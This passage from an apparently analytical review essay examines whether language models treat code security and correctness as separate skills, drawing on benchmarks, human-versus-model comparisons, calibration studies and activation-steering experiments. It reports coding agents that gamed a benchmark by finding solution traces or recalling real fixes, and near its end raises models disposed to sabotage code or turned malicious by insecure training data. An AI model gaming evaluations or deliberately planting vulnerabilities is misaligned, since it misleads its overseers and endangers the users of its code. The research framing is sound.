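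Reasoning had mixed effects. When GPT-5 went from minimal to medium reasoning, the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 26% to 38%, although pass@1 fell slightly. This is a small sign that security can improve even when correctness doesn't. Reasoning made no difference to this share for Claude Opus 4.7, and Qwen3-32B got worse on both measures.

Repeated attempts are a better test, because a model that lapses at random should often succeed on another try. GPT-5 wrote a correct and secure program on 10.3% of single attempts, averaged over the three languages. If every task had that same chance, five attempts would produce at least one success on

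$$1 - (1 - 0.103)^5 \approx 42\%$$

of tasks. The actual figure was 23.7%. On 46% of tasks, none of the five programs passed all the security tests, whether or not it worked. The same tasks defeat the model repeatedly, which random lapses explain poorly. It may lack a particular fact, it may never consider a particular attack, or the test may be faulty.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model what `os.path.join` does with an absolute path. A correct answer would show that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

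### A newer model on CWEval

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports results for a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages that tests each program for both function and security. Every model wrote five programs per task, without any instruction about security.

Four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, had a pass@1 between 70% and 77%, and 29.2% of their working programs failed the security tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a pass@1 of 84.7%, and only about 4% of its working programs failed the security tests.

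This is the best evidence that code gets safer as it gets more correct, but it is little more than two data points because the four open models scored so similarly. We also can't tell whether Sonnet 5.5 became safer because it got better at programming or because Anthropic trained it on security. CWEval dates from 2025, so its tasks may also have been in the training data.

CWEval provides little information about the security of programs that fail its correctness tests. None of those written by Sonnet 5.5 passed the security tests, and only 5% to 14% of those written by the open models did. Presumably a program that crashes or returns the wrong kind of answer usually fails both sets of tests, which would link correctness and security automatically.

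How secure a model looks depends heavily on the benchmark. DualGauge compares its own secure-pass@1 scores for three older models with their scores on CWEval and BaxBench, which asks for the server side of a web application and then attacks it:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 29.4% | 55.5% | 58.8% |
| BaxBench | 0.5% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| DualGauge | 2.2% | 4.5% | 10.2% |

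The three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but their scores differ widely. When *BaxBench* appeared in 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code on 60% of tasks. Vero, Mündler and Chibotaru reported that, on average, they successfully attacked more than half of each model's correct programs.

### Coding agents on real projects

Developers often use a model inside a harness, software that lets it read files, run commands and edit a project. The SusVibes benchmark tests combinations of models and harnesses on 200 tasks from 108 open-source projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, tested 12 combinations and found an average security score below 10%.

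Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists these results from April 2026. The last column assumes that every secure solution also worked:

| Harness and model | Functional | Secure | Secure, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
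| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |

The first two rows both show GPT-5.5. It solved 22 more tasks per hundred with Cursor than with Codex, but its security score was less than two points higher. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty at two to three points, so security may not have improved.

Cursor brought a large gain in working code but almost no gain in secure code. If it had only helped more of the same code run, for example by setting up the project, the extra solutions should have been secure as often as the others, and the security score would have been about 30%. Either Cursor mostly helped on tasks where security is harder, or something about it improved function but not security.

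Later models still score much lower on security than on function. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security, according to Endor Labs figures reported in a blog post (Hyrax, 2026). The abstract of an October talk about the leaderboard (Open Source Summit Europe, 2026) gives the best fair security score as 29%, while function scores can exceed 80%.

*Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes agents that cheated by finding traces of the solution in their workspace or reproducing the project's real fix from memory. This cheating and some scoring errors had inflated several results, notably those of Claude Opus 4.8. After corrections, security scores were still much lower than functionality scores.

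Endor Labs also found 22 tasks that only one combination solved securely, compared with 4 that only one combination got working. Endor Labs suggests that different agents have different strengths in security, but low success rates alone produce this pattern. If ten agents each have an independent 20% chance of solving a task, there is about a 27% chance that exactly one will solve it. At 80% each, that almost never happens.

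How researchers choose tasks also widens the gap. Every SusVibes task comes from a change in which a human programmer introduced a vulnerability, so the original human solutions would score zero for security. Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos (2024) deliberately wrote tasks for the benchmark in *SALLM* that have working but insecure solutions. Such benchmarks show that code can work and still be insecure, but they overstate how often this happens in everyday programming.

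### Human and generated code

Comparing models with people avoids some of these problems, because the tasks come from ordinary projects. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took Python and Java functions from GitHub and had three models write the same functions from their descriptions. They then ran static analysers on both the human and the generated code. On average, a model's Python had about 4,000 fewer defective functions than the human code but 5,000 more vulnerable ones. In Java, the models produced more of both.

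Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the study to C, for a total of 787,562 functions. The table gives the percentage of functions with at least one warning:

| Author | Python: defects | Python: security | Java: defects | Java: security | C: defects | C: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 55% | 5.6% | 34% | 3.0% | 46% | 8.9% |
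| OpenAI (GPT-3.5; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 39% | 8.0% | 35% | 8.2% | 42% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 8.0% | 70% | 19.6% | 49% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.1% | 46% | 6.7% |

GPT-3.5's Python has far fewer defects than the human code but more security warnings. Qwen2.5-Coder's Java also has fewer defects than the human code, but twice the rate of security warnings. This looks like good evidence that security flaws are separate from ordinary bugs.

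However, most of these "defects" are not ordinary bugs. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python came from one rule against accessing a class's internals from outside it, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. The most common defect in the models' code was an unused function argument. The study included no functional tests, so it compares security with tidiness more than with correctness.

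In Python, the human functions averaged 12.8 lines and GPT-3.5's averaged 6.8, so the model's code has even more security problems per line than the table suggests. The researchers think the generated functions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases.

In C, the models' apparent advantage in memory safety may just come from writing less code. Improta and colleagues report that all three models produced 23% to 51% fewer buffer overflow warnings than the human programmers, but the models also wrote much less code. If we estimate total lines by multiplying the number of functions by their average length, there were roughly 3.9 buffer overflow warnings per thousand lines for humans, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 5.5 for gpt-oss-20B and 8.5 for DeepSeek-Coder.

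These models are old, but newer ones still make such mistakes. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the tasks that had caused the most problems, and the analysers reported security issues in its code for about a third of them.

### Can models tell when their code is insecure?

A model that writes an insecure program might have low confidence that it is secure. In their calibration study, Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 Python programs. After each one, the model estimated the probability that the program worked and the probability that it was secure.

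A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% turn out to be secure. To measure this, the researchers sorted the programs into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\,s_i - c_i\,\bigr|$$

N is the total number of programs, nᵢ is the number in group i, sᵢ is the share of them that were secure, and cᵢ is the model's average confidence for that group. A perfect score is zero. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 20% of the time scores 0.7.

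All three models were overconfident. In the main results, their errors for security averaged 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41. For GPT-4o-mini, 34% of all programs were insecure even though the model had given them at least an 80% chance of being secure.

But the question didn't match the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the researchers counted a program as secure only if it did pass them. Suppose 30 of 100 programs work and 24 of those are secure. The correct answer to the question is 80%, but only 24% of all the programs count as secure, so a model that gave the correct answer every time would get an error of 0.56. Siddiq and colleagues found that calibration improved when they left out programs that didn't work, as we would expect if this mismatch were inflating the error.

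In a direct comparison, the models were also worse calibrated about function than about security, with errors ranging from 0.42 to 0.78 for function and from 0.16 to 0.43 for security. A model can lower its error just by being less confident about everything, so the lower errors for security don't mean that the models are better at recognising secure code.

A better test of GPT-4o-mini's estimates is whether they distinguish one program from another. About 14% of its programs were secure. If it had given every program a 14% chance of being secure, the average squared difference between its estimates and the outcomes would have been about 0.12. Its actual estimates scored about 0.38, so they were less useful than giving every program the same estimate.

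Calibration was even worse when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects, with calibration errors rising to around 0.7. Between 70% and 83% of all repairs failed or broke something even though the model was highly confident in them. All three models are well behind current ones, so newer models may judge their own code better.

### Finding vulnerabilities and avoiding them

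Recent models are good at finding vulnerabilities in other people's code. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 24% for security on SusVibes. Newer models also do well at finding and patching vulnerabilities, with GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each scoring about 78% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) as of November 2026.

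Part of the gap between how well models spot flaws and how well they write secure code is arithmetic, so the gap alone doesn't show that models fail to apply security knowledge. If a program has five places where a vulnerability could arise, a model that handles each place correctly 80% of the time would spot 80% of the flaws as a reviewer. As a writer, the same model would get all five places right only 33% of the time, even though its ability at each place is unchanged.

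The instructions also differ. A model looking for vulnerabilities has been told there may be some, whereas a request for a new feature usually doesn't mention attackers. The model may have the relevant knowledge but use it only when the task calls for it.

Models may have learned to find vulnerabilities simply by getting better at programming. That would support the view that knowledge of security comes with general coding ability. It wouldn't show that this ability makes models write secure code, since the SusVibes results suggest that a model can program well and still write insecure code.

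A fairer comparison would use the same code for both tasks. Researchers could have a model write a program, then ask it in a new conversation to look for vulnerabilities in that program. If it found a flaw, it must have already been able to recognize that flaw when it wrote the code. If it missed the flaw but found similar ones in other people's code, it would be worse at finding flaws in its own code.

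## Does a model represent security and correctness in the same way?

Some researchers have examined the numbers that models compute while reading or writing a program, to find out whether models use one skill or two for security and correctness. In the two studies that compared them directly, security and correctness looked largely unrelated. But when the same researchers used their findings to change the code the models wrote, security and correctness often changed together.

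### From activations to directions

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which the model's layers then adjust in turn. These lists are called activations. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

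Suppose we show a model many pairs of programs like the two versions of `find_user` and record its activations *a* at one layer. The simplest way to get a security direction is to subtract the average for the insecure versions from the average for the secure ones:

$$v_{\text{sec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\text{secure}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\text{insecure}_i)$$

Anything the two versions share, such as the task, cancels out. The same method gives a correctness direction from pairs of working and broken programs.

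Another tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns weights *w* and a constant *b* from labelled examples and then estimates the probability that a program is secure:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

If a probe does well on new programs, the activations contain information about security. The model may still not use that information when it writes code.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

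$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the directions (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, so moving along one also moves us some way along the other. Cosines between random directions in *d* dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

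Steering adds a multiple of such a direction:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model towards secure code, and a negative one pushes it away.

### Cosines in five models

Wendlinger and colleagues built their security directions from more than 400 artificial pairs of programs per language, each with a vulnerable version and a corrected one. Each prompt showed a model both versions, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose one. The researchers recorded the activations once with the secure answer filled in and once with the insecure answer. They also varied the order of the versions so that the effect of the letters would cancel out. For correctness, they put subtle bugs into working programs from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, and followed the same procedure.

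These are the cosines at layer 15:

| Model | Security and correctness (Python) | Security in different languages | Security and hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.09 | 0.72 to 0.92 | −0.21 |
| Code Llama | 0.19 | 0.86 to 0.95 | −0.31 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.30 | 0.87 to 0.89 | not measured |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.44 | 0.84 to 0.92 | not measured |

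The security directions for Python, C++ and Java are much closer to each other than the Python security direction is to the correctness direction. In Llama 3.1, security and correctness are no more alike than two random directions. In the other models, their cosine similarity is well above chance. The lowest value, 0.09 in Llama 2, is almost six times the spread expected of random vectors.

Comparing against random vectors is a weak test, though, because a model's activations don't spread out evenly in all directions, so even unrelated concepts can have sizeable cosines. Wendlinger and colleagues included hallucination as a concept unrelated to code. In all three models where they measured it, the cosine between security and hallucination was further from zero than the cosine between security and correctness. A cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 may therefore be little evidence of a shared skill.

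The high cosines between languages call for similar caution, because those directions came from the same dataset. Wendlinger and colleagues addressed this by building Python security directions from two other datasets. At layer 15, the three directions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1 and 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2. Changing the dataset alone therefore doesn't explain why the security and correctness directions are so far apart in these models. This comparison is the best geometric evidence that security has its own direction.

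Edit size may explain part of the distance. In the Java pairs, the secure and insecure versions differ in length by about 159 characters on average, whereas a subtle bug may change only one or two characters. A security direction could therefore partly reflect length or style in a way that a correctness direction does not.

### Is there one correctness direction?

Wendlinger and colleagues built several security directions but only one for correctness, so their work doesn't show how well two correctness directions would agree. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give reason to doubt that they would agree. They fitted correctness directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used them to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, a task where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

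A direction that marks correct programs in one dataset can be useless or misleading in another. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that involve external libraries, their best method picked the right program 71% to 77% of the time when they fitted the direction to other BigCodeBench tasks. When they fitted it to simple tasks written by a language model, the method picked the right program only 16% to 28% of the time, which was worse than guessing for three of the four models.

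Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that irrelevant differences between the programs, such as variable names, were to blame. So they took correct programs and introduced single faults, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction was good at telling the altered programs from the originals, but this didn't carry over to choosing among programs that models had written. The direction may have picked up signs of tampering. Wendlinger and colleagues also made their correctness pairs by putting bugs into working programs, so their direction could have the same weakness. If it does, the low cosines would measure how similar the security direction is to a direction for tampering, rather than to one for correctness.

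### Steering security on its own

Wendlinger and colleagues then steered six models as they completed 91 programs from CodeGuard+, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues had introduced with their constrained decoding. The table shows pass@1 and the percentage of working programs that were secure:

| Model | pass@1, steered away | pass@1, unsteered | pass@1, steered towards | Secure if working, away | Secure if working, unsteered | Secure if working, towards |
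|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Mistral | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.6 | 80.3 | 84.4 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Code Llama | 66.2 | 68.1 | 65.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 |

In the last four models, steering moved the share of secure code by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points in the intended direction each time. But steering towards insecure code barely changed pass@1 in Mistral and DeepSeek, and StarCoder2 wrote more working programs. If security were just part of correctness, making the code less secure should also have made it less correct.

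In Llama 3.1, by contrast, steering towards security raised pass@1 by 2.9 points but hardly changed the share of its working programs that were secure. Random vectors of the same length left pass@1 at 75.6, so the rise wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model. The security direction therefore mainly improved correctness in this model, even though its cosine with the correctness direction was only 0.02.

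The cosines also don't predict the effects on correctness in the other models. DeepSeek had the highest cosine and the largest gain in pass@1, but StarCoder2 had the second highest cosine and gained nothing. The steering happened in a middle layer, and later layers combine and transform the activations, so two directions at right angles in that layer may still have similar effects on the model's output.

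The security direction may not be specific to code either. In one example, Wendlinger and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 three times as strongly while it gave advice on planning an event. The model put more emphasis on safe locations and following regulations, as if the direction represented caution in general.

### Do different heads control security and correctness?

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, looked for the attention heads that influence security and correctness. They used programs that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written itself. For the security direction, they sampled ten answers to each prompt across five CWE classes in Python, labelled them with CodeQL and paired secure answers with vulnerable ones. For the correctness direction, they paired working programs with broken ones, using only programs that CodeQL had passed, so security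 flaws that CodeQL can detect don't influence this direction. They didn't match the security pairs on correctness, so the security direction may contain information about ordinary bugs.

To find influential heads, they used knockout, which means setting one head's output to zero and checking whether the model's preference for secure code changes. Let L(s) and L(v) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a secure program *s* and a vulnerable program *v*, and let L₋ₕ be the same quantity without head *h*. The head's effect is

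$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(L_{-h}(s) - L_{-h}(v)\big) - \big(L(s) - L(v)\big)\Big]$$

averaged over pairs. A negative value means that the model prefers the secure version less when the head is missing, so the head had been promoting secure code.

Security information that a probe can read from a model may have little effect on what the model writes. Yan and Yao ranked the heads by how well a probe could detect vulnerabilities from each one. Among the top 256, this ranking had almost no correlation with the knockout effects, and in every class the most influential head ranked 64th or lower. For cross-site scripting, steering the heads with the best probes reduced the vulnerable share only from 54.9% to 52.9%, whereas steering the influential heads reduced it to 17.6%.

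Yan and Yao describe the influential heads for security and correctness as "largely disjoint", and they see this as a reason to steer the two separately. But small sets drawn from a large number of heads will mostly differ anyway. If we choose two sets of *k* heads at random from the same *N* heads, we should expect them to share k²/N:

| CWE class | Heads in each set | Heads shared | Expected from the same 256 | Expected from all 1,024 |
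|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 32 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | 32 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64 | 25 | 16 | 4 |

The right column depends on how Yan and Yao chose which heads to test. For security, they tested only the 256 heads with the best security probes. They say they also found the correctness heads by knockout, but not which heads they tested for that. The higher expectations apply if they reused the same 256, and the lower ones apply if they tested all 1,024 or a separate 256 unrelated to the first.

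Under either assumption, security and correctness share at least as many heads as expected by chance in four of the five classes. (Another table in the paper lists 128 correctness heads for code injection, which would double both expected overlaps for that class.) The overlaps for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization are about three standard deviations above even the higher expectation, which suggests some shared mechanisms in those two classes. Most of the influential heads differ between security and correctness, but the counts provide no evidence that the model keeps the two separate.

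Yan and Yao also compared the two directions within each head. Averaged over all 1,024 heads, the cosine was between −0.16 and +0.08 in every class. They conclude that the directions are nearly perpendicular throughout the model, but averages can't show this. If half the heads had a cosine of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, the average would be zero even though the directions were closely related in every head. The average absolute cosine would be more informative.

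### Steering both at once

Yan and Yao's method, DuoSteer, adds a security direction at one set of heads, S, and a correctness direction at another, C:

$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha_s\frac{v_{\text{sec},h}}{\sigma_h}\,[h \in S] + \alpha_c\frac{v_{\text{cor},h}}{\sigma_h}\,[h \in C]$$

Here zₕ is the output of head *h* and σₕ is its usual spread. Each square bracket equals 1 if the head belongs to the set and 0 otherwise, so a head in both sets gets both pushes. They tested the method on 70 tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the other classes. CodeQL checked the programs for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged whether they worked. Each cell gives the vulnerable share first and the correct share second:

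| CWE class | No steering | Security direction only | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9%, 72.9% | 27.1%, 54.3% | 30.0%, 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9%, 90.2% | 17.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0%, 25.5% | 33.3%, 9.8% | 37.2%, 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9%, 41.2% | 7.8%, 60.8% | 7.8%, 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7%, 58.8% | 19.6%, 54.9% | 0.0%, 94.1% |

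Steering with the security direction alone reduced vulnerabilities in four classes but also made the code less correct in all four. Correctness fell most in path traversal, by 18.6 points, while security improved by only 5.8 points. In certificate validation, steering towards security instead made the code much more correct and very slightly less secure.

For cross-site scripting, DuoSteer still lowered the share of correct programs from 90.2% to 82.3% (from 46 to 42 of 51), while the number of vulnerable programs fell from 28 to 2. Yan and Yao also ran unit tests as a check on GPT-4.1, and found four fewer working programs. A difference of four programs could be due to chance, but correctness also fell slightly in this class when they repeated the experiment on another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

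Most surprisingly, when Yan and Yao kept the security push the same and added the correctness push, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 9 to 2 for cross-site scripting and from 10 to 0 for unsafe deserialization. The correctness direction came only from programs that CodeQL had already passed, so it shouldn't have contained any information about the flaws that CodeQL detects. The result suggests that security and correctness are linked somewhere in the process of writing code, even if their directions look unrelated.

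Yan and Yao's explanation is that the two directions are slightly opposed in such classes. A push towards correctness would then also be a small push away from security, whereas they say it contains a small push towards security.

Steering toward correctness may have worked partly because of how the correctness direction was built. Too few programs were both secure and correct, so the model was steered with the security direction to generate more secure programs, some working and some broken. The steering itself may have broken some of them. If so, the correctness direction could partly be correcting damage caused by the security direction, which would make it a less useful guide to how the model normally represents correctness.

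They also tried a single direction, from vulnerable and broken programs to secure and working ones. If one skill covered both properties, this should have worked well, but it did worse than DuoSteer in every class. For cross-site scripting, it left 49% of the programs vulnerable. This is good evidence against a single shared direction, although DuoSteer had an advantage because it has more settings and the researchers chose the best ones using the test tasks.

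Yan and Yao ranked the methods by multiplying the share of programs that were correct by the share that were secure. The result equals the share that were both correct and secure only if correctness and security are independent, which is the point in dispute. This hardly matters for cross-site scripting, where DuoSteer's true figure must be between 78.4% and 82.3%, but for path traversal the figure could be anywhere from 31.4% to 61.4%.

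The gains were largest where security and correctness shared the most heads. Adding the correctness direction raised the combined score by 50 points for unsafe deserialization, where 39% of the heads were in both sets, but did not raise it for certificate validation, where 6% were. The other three classes fall in between and rank in the same order on both measures. We would expect the opposite if using two directions helped because security and correctness used separate heads. But there are only five classes, and larger sets share more heads by chance.

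Some of the results also depend on the settings. When Yan and Yao chose the settings on separate programs instead of the test tasks, the combined score for code injection rose by less than a point, though the gains for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization stayed large. In the main results, the model always chose its most likely next token. When it chose tokens with some randomness, as models usually do in practice, DuoSteer scored 39.6% on unsafe deserialization instead of 94.1%, which was still about four times the score without steering.

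### Vulnerable, or not yet fixed?

A security direction could also reflect something other than security. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) compared C code from before and after security fixes, using eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They fitted a vulnerability direction to some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. In their main results, the vulnerable version lay further along the direction in 87% to 88% of pairs. Averages for different groups of models were slightly lower, at 83% to 86%.

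Single programs were much harder to classify. The best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.65, meaning that a randomly chosen vulnerable program would score higher than a randomly chosen secure one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two results are compatible because a program's position along the vulnerability direction depends mostly on other things about the code. Similarly, if we measure someone's height with and without shoes, we can tell which measurement includes the shoes, but we can hardly tell from a single measurement of a stranger, because people's heights differ by much more than the thickness of a sole. If the programs' scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.65 means that the average gap between vulnerable and secure programs is only about half a standard deviation.

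However, the direction may just distinguish unpatched code from patched code. In every pair, the vulnerable version is the code before a patch and the secure version is the code after it. If patched code tends to look different, perhaps because it has more checks or a tidier structure, the direction would capture that difference too. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may reflect code changes in general.

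Two of their findings make this more likely. First, the direction worked as well at layer 3 as at layer 23. Early layers mostly process individual tokens, and Wendlinger and colleagues found that these layers contribute little to separating secure from insecure code, so the signal at layer 3 could come from the wording of the patches. Second, a direction fitted to memory errors also ranked 80% of resource leaks correctly. Memory errors and resource leaks have little in common except that someone repaired them, though a general representation of risk would also transfer between them.

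Length is another possible clue, since the vulnerable versions in the main dataset were 20% longer on average. Melo and colleagues found that correcting for length hardly changed the results for single programs, but they give no corrected figure for ranking pairs.

The obvious control is to apply the same direction to ordinary bug fixes. If it put the unfixed version further along in only about half of the pairs, it would be specific to vulnerabilities. If it did so in 87%, either vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs share a direction, or the direction marks any code that comes before an edit. Testing changes that only tidy the code would help distinguish these explanations. Melo and colleagues ran neither control. They say that data on tidying is scarce for C, citing a C++ dataset with only 16 examples, but that doesn't justify leaving out ordinary bug fixes, which are plentiful. Without these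 comparisons, the 87% figure is weak evidence that models represent security separately.

### Corrections that also help ordinary code

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), steering a model towards security apparently also helped with tasks that have nothing to do with attackers. It shouldn't have helped with those if the model represents security and correctness separately.

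Yu and colleagues asked models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and most did no better than guessing. Linear probes on the activations of three Qwen2.5-Coder models were right 69% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model, 79% for the 7-billion and 82% for the 14-billion. They then computed a correction vector for each of nine CWE classes. As a model writes, a probe for each class checks the activations at every token, and the method adds that class's vector only if the probe flags a risk. The corrections fade as the program gets longer, because otherwise they would build up and distort the text.

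For the 7B model, one version of the method raised the security rate from 76.8% to 84.3%, and pass@1 on HumanEval from 79.9% to 82.0%. The gain in correctness is only three or four of HumanEval's 164 problems, which by itself could be noise. But Yu and colleagues tried four kinds of correction in each of the three models, and pass@1 rose in 10 of the 12 combinations.

They suggest that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, so steering away from one kind of flaw helps with the other. They cite two papers for this. One is the Chromium study by Camilo and colleagues, which found a positive link between bugs and vulnerabilities but described them as dissimilar groups.

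HumanEval problems are small, self-contained functions that give an attacker little to exploit. A probe that detected only vulnerabilities should rarely flag such code, so the corrections would have almost no effect. Since pass@1 changed, the probes must have flagged at least some ordinary code. They may have detected signs of ordinary bugs, as Yu and colleagues' explanation implies, or they may have produced false alarms that happened to do no harm. Comparing how often the probes flagged programs that failed their tests and programs that passed would help to decide between these explanations.

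Pushing the model towards security all the time made it worse at ordinary programming. Applying the corrections to every token, instead of only the risky ones, still raised the security rate to 81.7% but lowered the HumanEval score to 77.0%. Removing the gradual fading raised the security rate to 85.8%, slightly above the full method, but lowered the HumanEval score to 69.6%.

### Detecting mistakes without preventing them

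Researchers have had less success with steering towards correctness in general. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly blank text. In each model, a probe could distinguish working from broken attempts at the same problem better than chance, with peak AUROCs from about 0.68 to 0.82. For one model, DiffuCoder, the probe also worked on pairs that differed only in a small detail, such as `<` in place of `<=`, so it wasn't relying only on broad differences in style.

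But steering DiffuCoder along the same direction didn't help. It solved 43.3% of problems without steering, 42.9% when steered in random directions, 38.8% when steered towards correct code and 29.8% when steered towards incorrect code. Miglani and colleagues suggest that broken programs need many different repairs, and that steering in a single direction can't make them all.

Tahimic and Cheng report similar results in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they found a feature that they say reliably predicts incorrect programs, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of incorrect programs that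 the feature flags with the share of flagged programs that are incorrect.

That score is less impressive than it looks. The percentages Tahimic and Cheng report are consistent with a test set of 116 correct programs and 272 incorrect ones. On such a set, a detector that called every program incorrect would get an F1 score of 0.824.

Steering with a second feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. On the same assumption about the test set, that means it fixed 11 programs and broke 17. Removing the feature broke 84% of the correct programs, often leaving only comments or an empty answer. The model seems to need this feature to write any code, so the feature is unlikely to represent correctness in particular.

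Steering towards security has worked better than this, but that may be because insecure programs in the same class often need the same repair, not because security is a simpler, separate property. Steering worked best for deserialization, where the secure version replaced a dangerous function with a safe one in 71% of the pairs that Yan and Yao collected. It hardly helped with path traversal, where 64% of the pairs had no clear type of repair. An ordinary bug with a standard repair, such as a forgotten `return`, might be just as easy to steer away from.

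### What directions can show about skills

Even a cosine of zero between security and correctness wouldn't prove that they are separate skills. Yan and Yao also tried warning the model in the prompt about mistakes to avoid. In cases where the warning turned a vulnerable answer into a secure one, they measured how it changed the activations of the most influential security head. The change was almost at right angles to their security direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.02 for every class. Since the prompt and the steering both made the code more secure despite this, two parts of the same skill could also have a cosine near zero.

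There is also little evidence on whether the answer depends on the CWE class. Models represent different classes differently. Wendlinger and colleagues sorted vulnerable programs into four types with an F1 score of up to 0.72, using two numbers derived from Llama 3.1's activations. But these types differ in vocabulary as well as in the kind of mistake. For instance, code with unsafe deserialization often contains the word `pickle`, so a classifier may not need to recognise the flaw.

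The earlier examples suggest that a model should represent flaws honest users can run into most like ordinary bugs. Memory errors and missing permission checks would test this most clearly, but Yan and Yao's five classes include neither. In their data, certificate validation was slightly aligned with correctness, with an average cosine of 0.14 at the most influential heads, even though an honest user would rarely notice a missing certificate check. Cross-site scripting was slightly opposed to correctness, at −0.12, even though a harmless name containing a `<` can break a page.

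The security studies also examined activations only from small models, with at most 16 billion parameters, and most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Melo and colleagues found almost the same results for models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, but Yu and colleagues' probes were more accurate on larger models. Today's leading models may well represent security in more detail, but outside researchers can't check because the companies don't share the models' activations.

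## Does a model treat insecure code as a mistake or as harm?

A model may write insecure code because it lacks the skill to write secure code, or it may have the skill but be disposed to write insecure code anyway, like a capable programmer who sabotages a client.

A model's disposition can produce ordinary bugs too. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained good code, and concluded that the model was capable of better work. Codex seems to have been matching the code in its prompt, which requires no intent to harm. However, some models trained on insecure code start to look malicious.

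### Training on undisclosed vulnerabilities

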